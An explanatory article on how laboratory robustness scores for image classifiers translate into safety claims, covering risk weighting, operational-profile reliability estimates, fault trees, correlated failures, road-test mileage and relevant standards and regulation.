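Nobody could have predicted the 21% refusal rate from accuracy on stored photographs, because that accuracy covers only the images that the system grades. If the system is right on 95% of the images it grades but refuses 21% of all images, it gives a correct answer for only 75% of the images that nurses submit. A test with deliberately darkened photographs might have revealed the sensitivity to lighting, but someone would also have had to visit the clinics to learn how dark their photographs were.

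A larger follow-up, reported by Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, had more favourable results. It covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. For retinopathy severe enough to threaten sight, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the retina specialists who checked its results. The laboratory scores had thus been a good guide to accuracy on usable photographs, but they did not measure how many photographs would be usable.

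## From a score to a claim about safety in operation

A company usually has to decide whether a classifier is safe enough before there is any record of its performance in use. The company has laboratory scores for separate conditions, such as fog, sensor noise or deliberate attack. To turn these scores into a claim about safety, it also needs to know how often each condition will occur in use and how much harm an error would do.

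### Risk as likelihood combined with harm

In decision theory, risk is expected loss, with each possible outcome's damage weighted by its probability. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, applied this definition to classifiers. If $D$ is the distribution of images in the intended place of use, $\mu_x$ the distribution of perturbations of an image $x$, and $L$ the damage that follows from the classifier's answer, the risk is

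$$\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu_x}\big[L(f(x+\delta))\big].$$

The distributions have to describe a particular place, for example a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1% chance that someone has attacked a street sign. The loss has to reflect the consequences of each error. Overlooking a pedestrian on the road is worse than overlooking one who stands where the car can't drive, although counting errors would treat them the same. Schwerdtner and colleagues leave the design of such loss functions to later work.

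Adversarial risk is the special case in which every image is certain to receive its most damaging perturbation. A company that treats robust accuracy as its safety score therefore assumes an attack on every image.

### Stored results and risk indicators

Running the network is the most expensive part of the assessment, so Schwerdtner and colleagues store the results and reuse them:

1. Collect images from each environment, and draw perturbations of each kind, such as fog or sensor noise.
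2. Run the classifier on every combination and record the loss. Each entry in the resulting table belongs to one loss function, one image, one kind of perturbation and one random draw.
3. For each scenario, pick out the relevant entries and average them. The result is a key risk indicator.
4. Combine the indicators $\hat\rho_i$ with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1:

$$\hat\rho=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\hat\rho_i .$$

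If the company moves from a dry city to a rainy one, it changes the scenario weights and doesn't have to run the network again. A new scenario requires runs only on the new images. If the company also stores the classifier's predictions, it can change the loss function later. Attacks are less reusable, because each perturbation is made for one image and usually for one classifier.

The separate indicators also help engineers find the cause of a high total. If the indicator for rain is unusually high, for instance, they can check whether the training set had too few rainy images.

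Schwerdtner and colleagues tried the method on 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, all residual networks with 72 or 114 layers, trained in different ways. The perturbations fell into four groups: sensor effects such as brightness and rotation, random noise, simulated rain and fog, and three attacks. The loss counted changes in a classifier's answer, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

Adding Gaussian noise and ordinary image variations to the training images made the networks more robust to both random noise and attacks, by about as much as adversarial training did. A different training loss, called guided complement entropy, greatly improved results under attack but hardly changed the other indicators. This second finding deserves caution because all three attacks rely on gradients and none was adapted to the new loss, so misleading gradients could produce the same pattern.

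Schwerdtner and colleagues used the unweighted mean of all the indicators as the final score and picked the safest network from it. Equal weights are easy to apply, but they imply that attacks are as common and as harmful as fog. The researchers note that a specific application may call for more carefully chosen weights.

### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Consider two invented classifiers for road signs.

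| Scenario | Share of signs | Error rate of A | Error rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 94.9% | 1% | 3% |
| Fog | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Sign altered by an attacker | 0.1% | 80% | 20% |

With equal weights, B looks much safer because its mean error rate is 11.7%, compared with 30.3% for A. If the weights are the shares of signs, A is better. It makes 1,529 errors in 100,000 signs, only 80 of them on altered signs, while B makes 3,467.

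Now suppose an error on an altered sign does 100 times as much damage as any other error, perhaps because attackers choose dangerous junctions. If an ordinary error counts as one unit of damage, A's errors do 9,449 units and B's do 5,447, so B is again the less damaging classifier. The two do equal damage when an error on an altered sign is about 33 times as damaging as an ordinary one.

These calculations are all correct, but a company could pick the one that favours its product. A regulator who sees only the total can't detect this, so the company should publish the separate indicators and the weights. If one classifier has the lower loss in every scenario, no choice of weights can reverse the ranking.

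### Reliability from an operational profile

Software engineers call the frequencies with which different inputs occur in use the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, used it to estimate the probability that a classifier errs on the next input. Their method divides the space of possible inputs into small cells:

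1. Choose cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should belong to the same class.
2. Estimate the probability $\text{Op}_i$ that an input in use falls into cell $i$.
3. Draw random inputs within each cell and estimate the failure probability $\lambda_i$ there.
4. Weight each cell's failure probability by its frequency and add up the results:

$$\lambda=\sum_{i}\text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i .$$

Both factors are estimates, so each has a variance. If all the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is

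$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda]=\sum_i\Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\text{Op}_i]+\mathbb{E}[\text{Op}_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]+\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]\,\mathbb{V}[\text{Op}_i]\Big).$$

The brackets contain one term for the uncertainty in the frequency, one for the uncertainty in the failure probability, and a small one for both together. Adding 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate gives an upper bound at 97.5% confidence.

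The simplest tests used points in a square instead of images. In the main example, from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, Zhao and colleagues based the cell width of 0.004 on the smallest distances between points of different classes, which gave 62,500 cells. They estimated the frequencies by placing a smooth bump on every data point and adding up the bumps. The table compares the results with the ordinary test error.

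| Data | Test error | Mean failure probability, all cells equal | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the main example, weighting by frequency raises the estimate because the errors lie near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are most common.

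### Where the assumptions matter

If the test set is a random sample from the operational profile, its error rate estimates the same probability as the last column, and the two should agree apart from chance. For the points in a square, the weighted estimate is lower every time. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that the networks are robust, but their labelling rule may also explain the gap. Many cells contain no data point and hence no known class, so the method gives them the class that the network predicts most often there. If the network predicts the same wrong class throughout such a cell, the method treats that class as correct and counts no errors.

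The gap is widest for the sparse data, where the test error is almost ten times the estimate, and narrowest for the dense data. This pattern fits the labelling explanation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule fails in regions where the network does worse than random guessing.

The stated uncertainty is also far too small. In the main example, the estimate is 0.4891% and the upper bound is 0.4899%. (This bound follows from the formula only if the published variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound is about 0.88%.) The main weakness is the assumption that the cells' errors are independent, which Zhao and colleagues themselves call hard to justify. The smoothing width was 0.2, or 50 cells, so the frequencies of neighbouring cells are estimated from nearly the same data points and are too high or too low together. For 100 equally important cells whose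 frequencies are each uncertain by 10%, the total is uncertain by 1% if the errors are independent, but by 10% if they all go in the same direction.

The method is much harder to apply to images. Dividing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image into only ten intervals would give $10^{3072}$ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a network to compress each image to 16 numbers (8 for MNIST), estimated frequencies in the compressed space and tested only the most frequent cells. For CIFAR-10, they tested 23,000 cells at 6.74 seconds each, or about 43 hours of computing.

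On images, the estimates exceed the test error, probably because of the noise inside the cells. The method assumes that inputs are spread evenly over each cell. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the same work, uses a cell radius of 0.1 for CIFAR-10. That is about 25/255, three times the usual perturbation budget, and few photographs from a working camera contain that much random noise. The 23% figure is therefore closer to a failure probability for noisy images than to one for ordinary use.

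Dong and colleagues also changed how the cells are chosen. They draw a limited number of data points at random, estimate the failure probability $\lambda_i$ around each, and compute

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_i w_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the estimated frequency of inputs near point $i$. As described, this counts frequency twice. If the data follow the operational profile, common inputs already appear more often among the points drawn, and the weights then favour them again. Take two kinds of image that fill equally large parts of the compressed space and make up 90% and 10% of the data. The weighted average gives the rarer kind only 1.2% of the total weight. A plain average over the random points would avoid this error, which matters most for the rare inputs that a safety assessment is supposed to cover.

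Dong and colleagues applied their method to classifiers trained with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability for the image benchmarks and for a simulated underwater robot. But on a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, it cut average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81. The researchers warn that such a large loss may make the classifier less reliable overall.

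The profile is often wrong from the start, because developers tend to collect equal numbers of images for each class. But correcting it takes little work, because nobody has to label the classes to count how often each kind of input occurs. The operator can keep updating the profile from the camera's images after deployment.

### A million decisions a day

Two cells are enough to show a deployer the effect of a profile. Suppose a classifier makes a million decisions a day on two kinds of input.

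| Input | Number a day | Failure probability | Errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Rare | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

The classifier's average accuracy is 99.979%, but it makes about 210 errors a day, 200 of them on the rare inputs. Making it ten times as reliable on ordinary inputs would prevent nine errors a day, while halving its failure probability on the rare ones would prevent 100.

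If the share of rare inputs doubles to 0.2%, perhaps because winter brings more fog, the total rises to about 410, even though the classifier and its worst-group accuracy of 80% are unchanged. Average accuracy drops only to 99.959%, a change that most monitoring would miss.

These numbers are hard to measure with a plain random test because a sample of 10,000 images would contain only about ten rare ones. If the classifier got two of those ten wrong, the exact 95% interval for its failure probability on rare inputs would run from 2.5% to 56%, or about 25 to 556 errors a day.

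It is better to measure the two factors separately. The company could deliberately collect 1,000 rare images and find 200 errors, giving an estimated failure probability of 20% with a standard error of 1.3 points. It could then go through 100,000 logged images and count about 100 rare ones, giving an estimated share of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 points. By the variance formula above, the estimate of 200 errors a day has a standard deviation of about 24. Adding the ten ordinary errors gives an upper bound of about 256 a day at 97.5% confidence. Roughly 70% of the variance comes from the share of rare inputs, so the company would gain more by counting rare images in a larger log than by labelling more of them.

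The figure of 1 in 100,000 for ordinary inputs needs evidence too. By the rule of three, supporting it requires 300,000 independent images without an error.

To turn the counts into a risk, the company must also assign a cost to each kind of error. If an error on a rare input costs €10 and one on an ordinary input costs €1,000, the 10 errors on ordinary inputs cost €10,000 a day and the 200 on rare inputs cost €2,000. The rare inputs would then account for most of the errors but a small part of the total cost.

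### Why an adversary breaks the calculation

Unlike fog, attacks become more common when a classifier handles them badly. A pattern of marks might always cause an error but occur by accident on only one input in a billion. At a million decisions a day, it would cause one error every 1,000 days. If an attacker discovered the pattern and uploaded 10,000 copies of it a day, it would cause 10,000 errors a day, almost fifty times as many as all the other inputs together. The failure probability was correct for the old profile, but that profile would no longer describe the inputs the classifier receives.

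For the same reason, a partial repair may help less than calculated. An attacker who succeeds in 20% of attempts needs five attempts on average for one success. If the company halves the success rate, the attacker needs ten. If attempts take little time or money and nobody notices them, the number of successful attacks can stay the same. The repair helps if attacks now take too much time or money, or if the extra attempts lead to the attacker being detected.

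A fixed share of attacks, such as the 0.1% in the city example or $q$ in Goodfellow's comparison of two kinds of training, is thus an assumption about how attackers will respond to the classifier. It can be useful for exploring hypothetical cases, but past frequencies don't justify it. It is more informative to leave attacks out of the average and report their success rate separately, along with the cost of an attempt and the greatest damage a success could do.

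### From the classifier to the whole system

Zhao stresses that safety is a property of a whole system. A car or a robot may have a second sensor, an emergency stop or a human supervisor, and a classifier's score doesn't account for any of these. Zhao describes the step from such scores to a claim about the system's safety as an open research question.

Dong and colleagues carried out part of this step for their underwater robot, which inspects pipelines and power cables. They began with a hazard and operability study, in which experts go through each flow of data and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or missing. A wrong answer from the object detector could cause erratic steering, an unsafe distance from the equipment or a collision. Possible safeguards include acoustic guidance and a rule to stay further from the equipment when the detector is uncertain.

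They then drew a fault tree, a diagram that connects failures of components to a failure of the system. With made-up numbers, it works like this. The robot comes too close to a cable if the classifier mistakes the object and the sonar also fails to warn, or if a thruster fails. Let the sonar fail in 1 approach in 1,000 and the thruster in 1 in a million. If the operator accepts one dangerous approach in 100,000, the classifier may fail in up to 0.9% of approaches, because

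$$0.009\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}+\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

A failure rate that seems alarming can therefore be acceptable if there is a good backup. Without the sonar, the same classifier would endanger the cable in almost one approach in a hundred.

The limit for the whole system has to come from elsewhere, and Dong and colleagues list several principles in use. British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the robot, they suggest comparing it with human divers and remote operators, but note that data on how well those people perform may be lacking.

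#### Failures that occur together

The multiplication in the fault tree is valid only if the components fail independently. Suppose a vehicle has two cameras, each with its own classifier. Fog affects 1% of approaches. Each classifier misses the object half the time in fog and 0.5% of the time otherwise, so each fails in about 1% of approaches overall. If the failures were independent, both would fail in about 1 approach in 10,000. The correct figure is about 1 in 400, because fog affects both cameras at once. A sonar or radar that works in fog may be a better backup than a second camera, even if its own failure rate is higher.

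Successive video frames raise the same difficulty. If a system takes a majority vote over five frames and each frame is independently wrong 10% of the time, the vote is wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if mud on the sign causes the errors, all five frames are likely to be wrong, and the vote may still fail 10% of the time.

Tests are affected as well, because the per-input misclassification probability assumes that successive inputs are independent. If they were independent, 30,000 correct frames would put an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure probability. But if the frames come from 1,000 drives past a sign, and the classifier tends to get either all or none of the frames in a drive right, they provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 3 in 1,000.

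#### Failures per decision and failures per hour

Zhao distinguishes systems that act on demand from those that run continuously. An emergency shutdown system in a nuclear plant has a probability of failure per demand, while flight control software has a failure rate per hour. Converting one into the other requires knowing how often demands occur. If a car dangerously misreads one sign in 10,000 and passes two signs per mile, it dangerously misreads a sign every 5,000 miles on average. Converting a figure per frame also requires working out how frame errors combine into a misread sign.

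#### Human checks

A company can send doubtful cases to human reviewers. In the million-decisions example, it might send them the 1% of images with the lowest confidence, or 10,000 a day. If these contained 150 of the 210 errors, the other 60 would remain, along with any mistakes the reviewers made. At 30 seconds per image, the reviews would take 83 hours of work a day, which is more than ten full-time jobs. The refused photographs in the Thai clinics show that a fallback can also burden the people it is meant to protect.

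#### Changes after deployment

Both the profile and the classifier change over time. Dong and colleagues recommend estimating the profile continuously and using statistical tests to detect sudden changes. They also propose safety arguments that engineers update as new data arrive. A retrained classifier may fail on inputs that the old version handled, so test results for the old version apply to the new one only as far as the company can show that the two behave alike.

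### How much driving would show that harm is rare

Harm can also be measured directly, without the chain of estimates. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel for such a measurement. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. The table assumes a test fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year in total.

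| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than with human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The death rate is lower than with human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | about 5 billion | about 230 years |

The first row applies the rule of three to miles. The second requires about 96 deaths, so no one would choose to run it as a test. The last row follows from their formula for a significance test. Even after 5 billion miles, the safer fleet would have only about an even chance of passing.

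Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are more common. Humans have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet with no injuries would need to drive about 3.9 million miles, or roughly two months, to show that its rate is no higher. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015 and had been in 11 crashes, none of them fatal. That was too few miles to compare them with human drivers on injuries or deaths.

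Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove a car's safety by test driving alone before they release it. Their arithmetic still holds, but large fleets on the road can now cover the miles quickly. At the pace that Tesla claims for its whole fleet, including manual driving, 275 million miles take less than a day and a half. Most of the problem is then what the miles represent. Supervised driving measures the car and driver together, and the earlier miles may no longer apply after a software update.

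A classifier's error rate takes far less data to measure than its death rate, because errors are much more common. But the probability that an error leads to a death is as hard to measure as the death rate. Before release, a company that wants to make a claim about deaths has to estimate that probability from fault trees, simulations and records of similar systems.

### What standards and the law require

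Several standards cover parts of this work, but none sets a minimum robust accuracy or a maximum failure probability for image classifiers in general. ISO/IEC 24029 covers methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, including formal verification. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken, for example because a camera system can't cope with glare. It requires developers to define a criterion for acceptable remaining risk and show that the vehicle meets it. ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar reasoning to AI in road vehicles, from safety requirements for the vehicle down to requirements for the model and its data.

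Zhao points to IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, which sets numerical limits on failures of a whole safety function according to how critical it is. At the standard's four levels, a function that acts on demand must fail less than once in 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 demands. A classifier could be part of such a function, but its share of the allowed failures would depend on the backups around it.

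Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no numerical minimum. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, note that the Act encourages the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but that robustness still lacked standardised, widely applicable ones. They propose reporting the average distance to the nearest error, using attacks for an upper estimate and the CLEVER score for a lower one. In their experiments the attacks worked well, but CLEVER fell short of expectations. Because the CLEVER score is not a guaranteed lower bound, the two estimates can't prove that a classifier reaches any required minimum.

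An amendment has also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Unless a European standard sets a measure and a threshold before then, each provider will have to choose and justify its own.
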